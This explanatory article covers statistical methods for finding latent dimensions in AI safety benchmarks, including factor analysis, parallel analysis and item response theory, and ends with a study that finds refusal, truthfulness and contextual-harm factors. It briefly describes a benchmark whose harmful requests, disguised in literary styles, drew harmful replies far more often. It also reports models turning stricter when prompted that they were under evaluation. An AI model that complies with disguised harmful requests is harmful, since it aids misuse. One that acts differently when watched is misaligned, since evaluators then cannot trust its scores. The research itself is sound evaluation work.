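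Pearson and colleagues compared ten methods on 216,000 simulated samples with a known number of factors. The eigenvalue-above-one rule found the right number 79% of the time, but in about 10% of samples it found at least two factors too many. An automated scree test did worse, at 64%. The component version of parallel analysis was right 81% of the time and never found too many factors. The factor version was right 94% of the time.

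These methods will probably be less accurate on the safety tables in the previous sections, which have fewer than 200 models and sometimes only eight benchmarks. The simulated samples had 200 or 500 rows and at least four tests per factor. Even in the simulations, most of the methods found too few factors when there were many factors and few tests for each.

The factor version also depends on how the analyst estimates the shared variance. William Revelle's *fa.parallel* page for the psych software package, on R Documentation, gives an example with 25 questionnaire items designed to measure five traits. Parallel analysis suggests five factors with 200 people or fewer and six with 1,000 or more. If the analyst estimates the shared variance from a five-factor fit instead of a one-factor fit, it suggests twelve.

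A dominant dimension can also hide weaker ones, which Dobriban and Owen (2017) call shadowing in *Deterministic parallel analysis*. In the example, readiness to refuse accounts for 2.47 of the four units of variance, leaving an average of 0.51 for each of the other three components. But in the random tables, all four units are still spread across the components, so the next real eigenvalue must exceed a random one of about 1. Dobriban and Owen suggest subtracting a dominant factor from the data and testing what remains. In their simulations, this made weaker factors easier to detect, but the number of factors selected also varied more. Shadowing is likely in a safety suite with five refusal tests.

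### Fit indices and held-out prediction

Another approach is to fit one factor, then two, then three, and check how closely each fit reproduces the observed correlations. A statistic called χ² summarises the mismatch, and it grows with both the size of the mismatch and the number of AI models in the sample. The degrees of freedom (df) are the number of correlations left over after estimating the loadings. Sampling error alone would produce a χ² of about df.

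The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the excess over that amount, per degree of freedom and per model. With n models:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1))]

The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the excess with that of a baseline fit in which all the tests are unrelated, marked here with a zero:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

A negative excess counts as zero. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the conventional cut-offs of an RMSEA below 0.06 and a CFI above 0.95.

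Suppose an analyst has scores for 134 models on eight tests, and the baseline has a χ² of 500. The baseline has 28 degrees of freedom, one for each correlation between two tests.

| Invented fit | χ² | df | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 60 | 13 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Three factors | 20 | 7 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

The three-factor model passes on CFI but clearly fails on RMSEA. Its CFI is high because it explains most of the baseline model's misfit, while its RMSEA is high because the remaining misfit is divided by only seven degrees of freedom. To reach an RMSEA of 0.06, the model would need a χ² of about 10. Fit criteria can disagree like this on real data too, as they did for Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

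Adding factors always lets a model fit the existing data more closely, including the noise. Held-out prediction guards against this by hiding some of the data and checking how well each model predicts it. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) describes a version for individual pass-or-fail answers. The analyst randomly divides the answers into five sets, fits the model to four of them and predicts the fifth, repeating this until each set has been predicted. The analyst then adds up the squared errors and chooses the number of dimensions with the smallest total.

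The hidden score must not be used to predict itself, but it is easy to use it by accident. If an analyst estimates loadings without model A but then uses all of A's scores to estimate its position on the factors, each of those scores helps predict itself. *Double Cross Validation for the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models* (2019) avoids this by leaving out the model's row when estimating loadings and the target test when estimating the model's position.

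When an AI model is held out, the remaining data may still contain a near-copy of it. A fit with too many dimensions could then predict the held-out model's scores well by fitting the quirks of its family. Holding out whole families at a time is a fairer check of whether a dimension would appear in new models.

### How much structure noise can produce

Random matrix theory gives a quick estimate of the largest eigenvalue that unrelated tests will produce by chance. For p tests and n models, it is about

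(1 + √(p/n))²

Dobriban and Owen replace the simulated data with a threshold based on a more general version of this limit. The simple formula assumes random, independent entries and becomes accurate as tables grow, so it is only a rough guide for a small table.

| Tests or items | Models | Approximate largest eigenvalue from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 134 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 398 | 81 | 10 |

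An eigenvalue of 2 would therefore stand out in the table with 134 models but not in the one with 18. The bottom row is for a table the same size as the HarmBench data from Stewart and colleagues. A table with 81 models can have at most 80 eigenvalues above zero, and in random data of this size those 80 would share all 398 units of variance. The same theory puts the smallest of them at about 1.5, so an analyst who kept every eigenvalue above 1 would find 80 dimensions in random data.

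The formula and ordinary parallel analysis both assume that the rows are independent, but AI models are not. If 134 related models carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the noise limit for eight tests would be about 2.1 instead of 1.5. The random tables in a parallel analysis would still have 134 independent rows, so the threshold for the real eigenvalues would be too low. Some dimensions that pass could then come from the particular model families in the sample.

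### The effective dimension of a benchmark

Some researchers summarise all the eigenvalues in a single number instead of choosing a cut-off. The participation ratio, or effective dimension, is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio ranges from 1, when one component accounts for all the variance, to the number of tests, when the components share the variance equally. In the four-test example it is 4² / (2.47² + 1.00² + 0.33² + 0.20²) = 16 / 7.24 = 2.2.

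*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied this statistic to 22 benchmarks, using results from more than 8,400 model evaluations. The benchmarks cover areas such as coding, mathematics, general knowledge and software tool use, but none is a safety benchmark. Sha and Zhao subtracted each task's average score but did not standardise the tasks, so tasks with more varied scores affect the result more. If truthfulness in the four-test example had half the standard deviation of the other tests, their version would give 1.7 instead of 2.2, even with the same correlations. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses eigenvalues that add up to the number of benchmarks, as in the example, so figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

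The values ranged from 1.2 for the GAIA and EvalPlus benchmarks to 33 for one version of BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks. The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, had an effective dimension of 1.7 across 4,576 models. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30.

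Sha and Zhao warn that the statistic is "a screening statistic rather than a literal factor count". One reason is that pass-or-fail answers contain a lot of noise, which spreads variance over many small components. When they simulated benchmarks with a known number of dimensions, the effective dimension was 1.5 to 8 times too high, although it usually put the benchmarks in the right order. Their comparison of methods on four real benchmarks shows how far the numbers can diverge:

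| Benchmark | Effective dimension | Parallel analysis | Eigenvalues above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 6.2 | 3 | 6 |
| SWE-bench (fixing bugs) | 7.9 | 4 | 27 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 28.9 | 9 | 43 |

Even the nine dimensions for BigCodeBench may be too many to interpret. A separate test with shuffled columns found eight. When Sha and Zhao repeatedly split the models into random halves, the largest component was similar in both halves (average correlation 0.86), the second was less similar (0.69), and the rest were unstable. The number of dimensions also depends on how many models are included, since cutting the sample from 153 to 10 reduced the effective dimension from 29 to 7.

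Sha and Zhao also call the statistic an upper bound on the number of dimensions, but the BFCL row contradicts this, with an effective dimension of 1.5 and three dimensions from parallel analysis. The statistic can be lower than the number of dimensions because squaring the eigenvalues gives the larger ones so much weight. For example, two real dimensions with eigenvalues of 10 and 2 have an effective dimension of 144 / 104 = 1.4. A value near 1 on a safety suite would therefore mean that one dimension dominates, but there could still be a second.

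### Rotating the axes

Once an analyst has settled on two or more factors, the correlations still don't determine where the axes should go, as Thurstone pointed out. Suppose a suite has two refusal tests and two truthfulness tests. The tests correlate at 0.72 within each pair and at 0 between pairs. Both of these sets of loadings fit perfectly:

| Test | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Rotated axis 1 | Rotated axis 2 |
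|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Refusal 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Truthful 1 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Truthful 2 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.85 |

With the original axes, an analyst might report a general safety factor and a second factor that contrasts refusal with truthfulness, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give a refusal factor and an uncorrelated truthfulness factor instead. Both solutions imply the same correlations between tests. For a refusal test and a truthfulness test, the original loadings give 0.60 × 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.60 = 0, and the rotated loadings also give 0. A claim that AI models have a "general safety factor" may therefore depend on the analyst's choice of axes.

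Most analysts choose axes that give each test a large loading on one factor and loadings near zero on the others. Varimax, the most popular method, does this by making the squared loadings on each factor as unequal as possible. In the table, the squared loadings are all 0.36 on the original axes and either 0.72 or 0 on the rotated axes, so varimax produces the rotated axes.

Varimax is an orthogonal rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique rotation lets them correlate. If the refusal and truthfulness tests correlated at 0.36 instead of 0, an oblique rotation could keep the clean loadings of 0.85 and 0 by giving the two factors a correlation of 0.5 (0.85 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.36). An orthogonal rotation would have to give each test a loading of 0.82 on one factor and 0.22 on the other. The two solutions fit equally well, but the oblique one is easier to read and shows how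 the factors are related. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used an oblique method, oblimin, which makes sense for safety because developers who train hard for one safety trait have no obvious reason to neglect the others.

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that the axes are not always arbitrary. The classic objection assumes normally distributed factors, whose cloud of points looks the same from every angle. If the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the points form streaks that varimax can line the axes up with. They show such streaks in the words of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, where most topics are absent from most articles.

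Safety scores are a less promising case. Readiness to refuse probably varies to some degree among almost all models, and safety factors may well correlate, which would violate the independence assumption. The samples are also small. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives how many observations are enough for varimax to recover the right axes, and this number rises steeply as the factors approach a normal distribution.

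Rotation doesn't help when only two tests load on a factor. If the factor is unrelated to the others, both loadings have to be estimated from one number, the correlation between the tests. A correlation of 0.5 fits loadings of 0.71 and 0.71, 0.90 and 0.56, or 0.60 and 0.83, so the analyst can't tell which test measures the factor better.

If the factor correlates with others, the remaining tests help somewhat in estimating the two loadings. Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.30 and 0.20 with a test of another factor. Their loadings should then be in the ratio 3 to 2, which makes them 0.87 and 0.58. But with 134 models, each of those correlations has a standard error of about 0.08, so the ratio is very uncertain. A third test of the same trait would help much more, because three correlations can determine three loadings, as in the hand calculation above. It would also make it easier to notice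 if the first two tests correlated only because they used the same scoring program.

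## Modelling single answers with item response theory

Factor analysis works on benchmark scores, but it can mislead when each column records passes and fails on a single prompt, because the correlation between two such columns depends on how often models pass each one. Suppose 50% of models refuse one dangerous request, 95% refuse another, and every model that refuses the first also refuses the second. The responses are consistent with a single ranking of the models, yet the correlation is only 0.23, the highest value those rates allow. An analyst who factors many such columns may find one factor for easy prompts and another for hard ones, even if every prompt measures the same readiness to refuse.

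Item response theory (IRT) avoids this by estimating an item's difficulty separately from its link to the latent dimension. It also takes into account which items each model passed, information that an average discards.

### An equation for one answer

The most common IRT equation for AI benchmarks, the two-parameter logistic model (2PL), gives the probability that a model passes an item:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

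The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the item is a request for a phishing email, which a model passes by refusing. Then θ (theta) is the model's tendency to refuse, and it stays the same for every item. The difficulty b is the value of θ at which a model has a 50% chance of refusing. A well-disguised request has a high b, because only the strictest models refuse it. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of refusal rises with θ around b.

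If a = 2 and b = 0.5, a model at θ = 1 refuses with probability σ(2 × 0.5) = 0.73, and a model at θ = 3 refuses with probability σ(2 × 2.5) = 0.993. If a were 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.56 and 0.78, so a refusal would be weaker evidence about the model's θ. A probability of 0.73 means that about 73% of models at θ = 1 would refuse this request, although any one of them might give the same reply every time.

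Papers usually call θ "ability", which is misleading for refusals, since a model that refuses everything gets the highest θ. The θ scale has no natural zero or unit. The probabilities stay the same if we add 10 to every θ and b, or if we double every θ and b and halve every a. Analysts often fix the scale by giving θ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. On that scale, an item's discrimination a corresponds to a factor loading of roughly a / √(a² + 2.9), so an item with a = 2 has a loading of about 0.76.

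Two models with the same average score can have different values of θ. Suppose four prompts have a difficulty of 0, and two have a discrimination of 2 while the other two have 0.5. One model refuses only the two high-discrimination prompts, and another refuses only the two low-discrimination ones. Both score 50%, but the first model's estimated θ is 0.86 and the second's is −0.86. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations assume about capability, warns that such differences are easy to misread when evaluators don't say which definition of capability they are using.

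Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found this pattern in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On its questions about government and politics, models with similar average scores fell into separate bands with different θs, and most of the models in one band were derived from Mistral's. The bands nearly merged when the researchers weighted each question by its discrimination. They point out that the 2PL nearly guarantees this because it estimates θ from the weighted sum, so the merging isn't evidence that the families behave alike. Some questions may still be easier for one family than for other models at the same θ, which psychometricians call differential item functioning.

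The weights reflect how closely each item agrees statistically with the others, not how important it is. If models' refusals of a request about biological weapons are unrelated to their results on the rest of the benchmark, that request gets a low discrimination and hardly affects θ, even if failing it would be worse than failing all the other items.

### Information and precision

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer locates a model. For one item under the 2PL it is

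I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The total information is the sum of the information from each item, and the standard error of θ is about 1 / √(total information). The table shows the result for 100 items, all with a = 2 and b = 0.5.

| θ | Chance of refusing each item | Information per item | Expected failures in 100 | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 27 | 0.11 |
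| 2 | 0.953 | 0.18 | 4.7 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.027 | 0.7 | 0.61 |

The same 100 prompts give an estimate of θ accurate to about ±0.11 for a model at θ = 1 but only ±0.61 for one at θ = 3. When a model passes nearly every prompt, P is close to 1 and the total information is roughly a² times the expected number of failures. Prompts that the model is certain to refuse therefore add almost no information.

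These standard errors assume that a model's answers are independent once θ is known. Sending each prompt in a fresh conversation doesn't guarantee independence, because a model that misses the danger in one prompt will probably miss it in a reworded copy. If the 100 prompts were really 20 prompts with five near-copies each, the correct standard errors could be more than twice as large as the calculated ones.

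Testers can shorten a benchmark by keeping only informative items. They can also run an adaptive test, which updates the estimate of θ after each answer and then picks the most informative item for that estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, however, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) combined item selection with several latent dimensions and cut token use by more than 80% without making predictions worse. Short tests are better suited to repeated monitoring than to finding dimensions, because selecting items that fit the main dimension removes the evidence for weaker ones.

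### Can IRT separate models at the ceiling?

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate 2PL model to each of six safety benchmarks. They took results for four from HELM Safety and ran 29 models on the other two, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP. Where a judge had graded replies on a scale, they counted only the highest safety grade as a pass. They argue that θ still separates models whose raw scores have saturated.

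Their main example is Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts written by people, with results for 77 models. Sixty-seven of the models scored above 0.95, with θs from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could differ in θ by "nearly five standard units", according to the paper. On HarmBench, the 19 models that scored between 0.95 and 1.00 were also widely spread in θ.

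Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of θ but report no standard errors for these positions, though the raw scores allow a rough check. On 1,000 prompts, a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and 0.999 means one. If all the prompts had a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, these two models would be 3.8 units apart, with a standard error of about 1.0 on the difference. The gap is probably real, but that is already clear from the failure counts. A model with one failure and a model with two would be only 0.7 apart, with a standard error of about 1.2. The ratio of gap to error would be the same for any shared discrimination. Real prompts differ in difficulty and discrimination, so the true errors will be different, but the spread in θ alone isn't enough to show that the safest models are in the right order.

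Near the ceiling, the estimates also depend heavily on the prior, the distribution of θ that the analyst assumes before seeing the answers. A model that passes all 100 items in the table above has no finite best estimate from its answers alone, because a higher θ always makes a perfect record more probable. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which Spagliardi and colleagues used, gives an estimate of 2.65. Widening the prior's standard deviation to 2 raises the estimate to 3.25 and increases the gap between this model and one with a single failure from 0.25 to 0.60.

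The paper's "standard units" are not standard deviations of the model sample. If they were, and the θs were normally distributed, about nine of the 77 models would lie above 1.19, but at least 67 do. A difference of five units is therefore hard to interpret without the discriminations and standard errors.

On every benchmark, the rank correlation between θ and the raw score was at least 0.97, so IRT mostly keeps the existing ranking and spreads out the models at the top. It may well rank a few models more accurately by weighting their failures, but one changed verdict can greatly shift θ for a model with one or two failures. A direct test would be to estimate θ separately from two random halves of the prompts and check whether the 67 models keep their order.

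### Fitting many items with few models

Software has to estimate θ, a and b from the observed answers, since none of them is known beforehand. A common method, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that the models' θs follow a standard normal distribution. It finds the item parameters that make the observed answers most probable, averaged over that distribution. The analyst then uses those parameters to estimate each model's θ.

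With few models, the best-fitting value of a parameter can be infinite. Suppose six models have θs of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the first three fail an item of difficulty 0 while the rest pass it. The probability of exactly these answers is 0.14 if a = 1, 0.84 if a = 5 and 0.9999 if a = 20. Because the probability keeps rising with a, the software increases a until it reaches a limit on size or running time. An item's difficulty also diverges if every model passes it or every model fails it. Both problems become rarer with more models, because at least one is more likely to break the pattern. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) reports that standard IRT gave unusable estimates of a and b with 50 models.

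A prior on discrimination stops this by making extreme values less plausible. If the logarithm of a follows a standard normal distribution, a has a 95% prior probability of lying between 0.14 and 7.1. With that prior, the most probable discrimination for the item above is about 1.6. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this type of prior and another on the item's intercept (the product −ab).

Restraining the discriminations alone may not be enough. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried this with 15 models. The discriminations stayed below 1.7, but the fit never converged and the θs ran from −15.9 to 11.1. The 2PL depends only on the product a(θ − b), so spreading out the θs and difficulties could offset the smaller discriminations.

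Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested their priors with a split-half check. They randomly divided the models in half and fitted the 2PL to each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other, averaging over ten splits.

| Benchmark | Retained without priors | Retained with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
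| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The low figures without priors would be expected if many of the 25 items had ranked highest by luck. But the improvement with priors is partly automatic, because a very strong prior would pull every discrimination to the same value and give 100% retention, even if the remaining differences between items were pure noise. This is less of a concern if, as the researchers say, their priors left most discriminations unchanged, but the correlation between the two halves' discriminations would be a stricter test. The random halves also share model families, so retention might be lower if each family appeared in only one half.

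More prompts would do little to improve the estimates of the item parameters. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the errors in a and b shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, and the error in θ in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items. Halving the error in an item's discrimination (a) therefore takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again can reduce noise, but it doesn't increase the number of models. A table with 134 models and 5,000 items can thus give quite precise estimates of θ for most models but poor estimates of the parameters of individual items.

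*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted the 2PL to translations of the same mathematics problems and found that discriminations in different languages had an average correlation of only 0.10. The paper concludes that discrimination depends on how each language version is worded. Noisy estimates would also produce low correlations, so separating the two explanations requires checking how well discriminations agree between two samples of models in the same language.

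*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical tools became impractical on large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when the sample of models was small or its θs weren't normally distributed. One of the four tools was variational inference, the approximate method that Spagliardi and colleagues used on their 77 models, most of which scored near the ceiling.

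### Choosing the number of item parameters

The 2PL is one of four nested equations, each of which adds a parameter to the one before.

| Equation | P(pass) | New parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1PL | σ(θ − b) | Difficulty, with equal discrimination for all items |
| 2PL | σ(a(θ − b)) | Discrimination |
| 3PL | c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)) | A floor c, which even the lowest models reach |
| 4PL | c + (u − c)σ(a(θ − b)) | A ceiling u, which even the highest models can't exceed |

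On a multiple-choice test with four options, c might be 0.25 because of guessing. In a refusal test, a judge that passes some replies regardless of their content could create a floor, and a judge that wrongly fails some refusals could create a ceiling.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all four to each of their eight benchmarks. They compared the fits using AIC and BIC, which both reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. BIC's penalty is heavier in a sample of this size. The 2PL had a better AIC than the 1PL on every benchmark, but the 1PL had the better BIC on seven. They chose the 2PL because the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark and a likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discriminations on every benchmark. Some of that variation must be noise, given the split-half results, but it would be surprising if hundreds of differently worded prompts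 all separated models equally well.

The 3PL improved AIC only on HarmBench, possibly because of lenient judging, and the 4PL never did. Some of the larger models' fits evidently failed, which makes this comparison less informative. The 3PL contains the 2PL as a special case, so at its true optimum it can't fit worse. But on AdvBench and OR-Bench-Hard, its AIC is worse by more than the penalty for the extra parameters, which implies a worse fit to the answers. The researchers report that the 4PL has the same problem relative to the 3PL. They had to put priors on the floors and ceilings, which may explain part of the worse fits. A judge might still create a floor that can't be detected with only 170 models.

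Only models low on the dimension provide evidence about an item's floor, mainly by failing the item. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes an item that 92.4% of people answered correctly, where the estimated floor followed the prior. In its simulations, raising the number of test-takers from 1,000 to 64,000 cut the estimate's sensitivity to the prior from 0.310 to 0.033. Adding more items would not have helped, because each item has its own floor.

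### Several latent dimensions

Multidimensional IRT (MIRT) gives each model a position on several dimensions and each item a discrimination on each of them:

P(pass) = σ(a·θ + d)

With two dimensions, a·θ means a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂. The intercept d sets how easy the item is, and with a single dimension it equals −ab. Suppose refusing a disguised dangerous request depends equally on strictness (θ₁) and skill at spotting danger (θ₂), with a = (1, 1) and d = −1. A strict model that is poor at spotting danger, with θ = (2, −1), refuses with probability σ(2 − 1 − 1) = 0.5. A lenient model that is good at spotting danger, with θ = (−1, 2), has the same probability of refusing.

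The equation is compensatory, meaning that a high position on one dimension can make up for a low position on another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by voice when the image is too noisy. Compensation is less plausible for the disguised request, because a model that doesn't detect any danger has no basis for refusing, however strict it is. An analyst who expects compensation to fail needs a different equation, in which a model must be high on both dimensions to have a good chance of passing.

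MIRT has the same rotation problem as factor analysis. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the item's discriminations from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0) and the first model's position from (2, −1) to (0.71, −2.12). The product a·θ is 1 in both cases, so the probability is still 0.5, but the item depends on two dimensions under the original axes and only one under the new ones. Analysts therefore fix some discriminations at zero to get a unique solution, then rotate it as they would in factor analysis.

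### Two routes from answers to dimensions

The two-stage method fits a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gives every model one θ per benchmark, and then factor-analyses the table of θs. The one-stage method fits MIRT to all the items at once. Using the two-stage method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues factor-analysed a table of 134 models by eight θs and found three factors. Their one-stage fit used a table of 134 models by 5,055 items.

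The two-stage route assumes that each item depends only on its own benchmark's dimension, so that benchmarks are related only through correlations between those dimensions. If a benchmark's items also depend on something else, its θ will mix the two. Suppose half of every benchmark's items measure refusal and half measure truthfulness, and the two traits are unrelated. Each benchmark's θ will be roughly the same average of the two traits, so the θs will correlate almost perfectly and the second stage will find one dimension instead of two. The second stage also can't find a split that exists only within one benchmark, because that benchmark contributes a single column.

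One dimension can suit some items in a benchmark much better than others. Takayama and Shimizu examined the correlations between MMLU questions within individual subjects. In high school psychology, the largest eigenvalue was 12.7 times the second largest, which suggests that one dimension dominates. In abstract algebra, the ratio was only 1.7, so a single θ would be much harder to justify there.

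The one-stage analysis can test the assumption because it lets every item depend on every dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried one to four dimensions. For each number, they repeatedly fitted the item parameters to four-fifths of the models and calculated how probable the remaining models' answers were. The second dimension raised the log-likelihood of those answers by 14,718, the third by 6,794 and the fourth by 2,286. BIC was best with two dimensions, while AIC kept improving up to four. The researchers think these results agree with their two-stage analysis, with at least two solid dimensions and a third that adds less.

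One dimension is clearly too few for these results, but they don't show that three is the right number. Prediction was still improving at four dimensions, and the researchers didn't try five. They also held out groups of individual models rather than whole model families, which may have inflated the gain from extra dimensions.

The one-stage fit has up to about 25,000 parameters for only 134 models, so the researchers use it as a check and take their main results from the two-stage method. Each benchmark has 200 to 1,318 items, so noise in the first-stage θ estimates should weaken the second-stage correlations only slightly, except where most models score near the maximum.

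## Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied most of the methods described so far to a single table of safety results. Two of the four researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and two are independent. The team sent the prompts from eight benchmarks to 192 chat models through OpenRouter, which offers many developers' models through one interface. The models ranged from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. They collected one reply per prompt, with the temperature at 0 and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The benchmarks contained 5,255 items, of which 5,067 remained after cleaning.

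| Benchmark | What earns a model points | Scoring method | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in literary disguise | Language-model judge | 676 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language-model judge | 1,318 |
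| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Similarity to reference answers | 817 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Responding safely to risky questions | Classifier | 802 |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | 520 |
| Health-ORSC | Listed only as "contextual harm" | String matching | 200 |

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (AHB) is the newest of the refusal tests. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) took harmful tasks from AILuminate and rewrote them in styles borrowed from the humanities, keeping the harmful aim. Across 31 frontier models, the original prompts got a harmful reply 3.84% of the time, while the rewritten ones got one 36.8% to 65.0% of the time, depending on the style.

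The factor analysis used the two-stage method, so its table has a row for each of the 134 models with complete results and a column of θs for each benchmark.

### Counting the factors

| Factors | Variance explained | Reported fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 |
| 2 | 69% | CFI 0.88 |
| 3 | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

A one-factor model clearly fits poorly. With eight tests it has 20 degrees of freedom, so its RMSEA of 0.32 implies a χ² of about 290, whereas sampling error alone would produce about 20. Two factors fit much better, but only with three does the CFI pass the usual threshold of 0.95. RMSEA improved with each added factor but never fell to 0.06, which the researchers attribute to the small number of benchmarks.

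The percentages are shares of the variance in the table of θs. In their blog post, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the 77% as variation "across all the items", but the factor analysis used only eight scores per model, so it couldn't measure how well three factors explain the answers to the 5,067 prompts. The third factor adds 8 percentage points, or 0.64 of the table's eight units of variance, which is less than the one unit that each benchmark contributes.

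The factor version of parallel analysis kept three factors, while the component version kept two. In the factor version, the third eigenvalue exceeded the third eigenvalues from 1,000 random tables, but the fourth did not exceed the random fourth eigenvalues. In simulations by Pearson and colleagues, the factor version was right more often, but each simulated factor had at least four tests, whereas the second and third factors here have only two each.

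The item-level check with multidimensional IRT is also inconclusive. A log-likelihood is easier to interpret after dividing it by the number of answers and exponentiating, which gives the typical probability that the fit assigned to a held-out model's actual answer.

| Dimensions | Gain in held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability per answer | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 66.0% | 582,104 |
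| 2 | 14,718 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | 6,794 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | 2,286 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

Each extra dimension improves the fit to any one answer only slightly, but there are more than 677,000 answers, so the small improvements add up to large gains in log-likelihood. BIC is best with two dimensions. A parallel analysis of the item correlations allowed up to 22 components, which the researchers treat as an upper bound because the method overcounts when there are far more items than models.

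The abstract presents three factors as a main finding. In the limitations, however, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three, and in an appendix the only conclusion they call robust is "at least two latent abilities". The criteria support this more cautious claim, because all of them reject a single dimension, but the evidence for a third depends on the method.

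### What each factor contains

The researchers call the first factor refusal strictness. Models that score high on it refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB load on this factor with the opposite sign to OR-Bench-Hard. The same pattern appears even when the researchers fit only one dimension to the individual items, with average loadings of 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard.

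An experiment elsewhere in the study supports this reading. The researchers gave some models a system prompt saying that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every prompt, the models' θs on HarmBench's direct requests rose by a median of 1.69 and by as much as 3.94, on a scale where models typically differ by about 1. One would expect this increase if the scale measures strictness. It also means that a model's position depends on its instructions as well as its training.

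The second factor, truthfulness, consists of TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, whose θs correlate at 0.52. The third, contextual harm, consists of AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.01 with truthfulness and 0.65 with contextual harm. The researchers still consider contextual harm a separate factor because AdvBench and Health-ORSC don't trade off against OR-Bench-Hard as the other refusal tests do.

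The θs for AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, so models that refuse more disguised requests tend to do worse on truthfulness questions. The refusal strictness and truthfulness factors correlate at only 0.01, so the two tests would be almost uncorrelated if AHB loaded only on the first factor and TruthfulQA only on the second. Either at least one test also loads on another factor, or the three-factor fit misses this relationship. The researchers list each factor's members but not the full loadings, so it isn't clear which explanation is right.

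### When averaging cancels the signal

The researchers also tested seven ways of averaging the benchmarks. For each average, they calculated the mean correlation between its members. They then chose 25 items adaptively for each held-out model and measured how well those items recovered the models' ranking on the full average. A recovery of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Benchmarks averaged | Mean correlation | Recovery from 25 items |
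|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Five harm benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight, none reversed | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard, TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard (not reversed) | −0.18 | 0.79 |

The first and last rows contain the same three benchmarks and the same replies, and differ only in the direction of OR-Bench-Hard. Reversing it raises recovery from 0.79 to 0.96.

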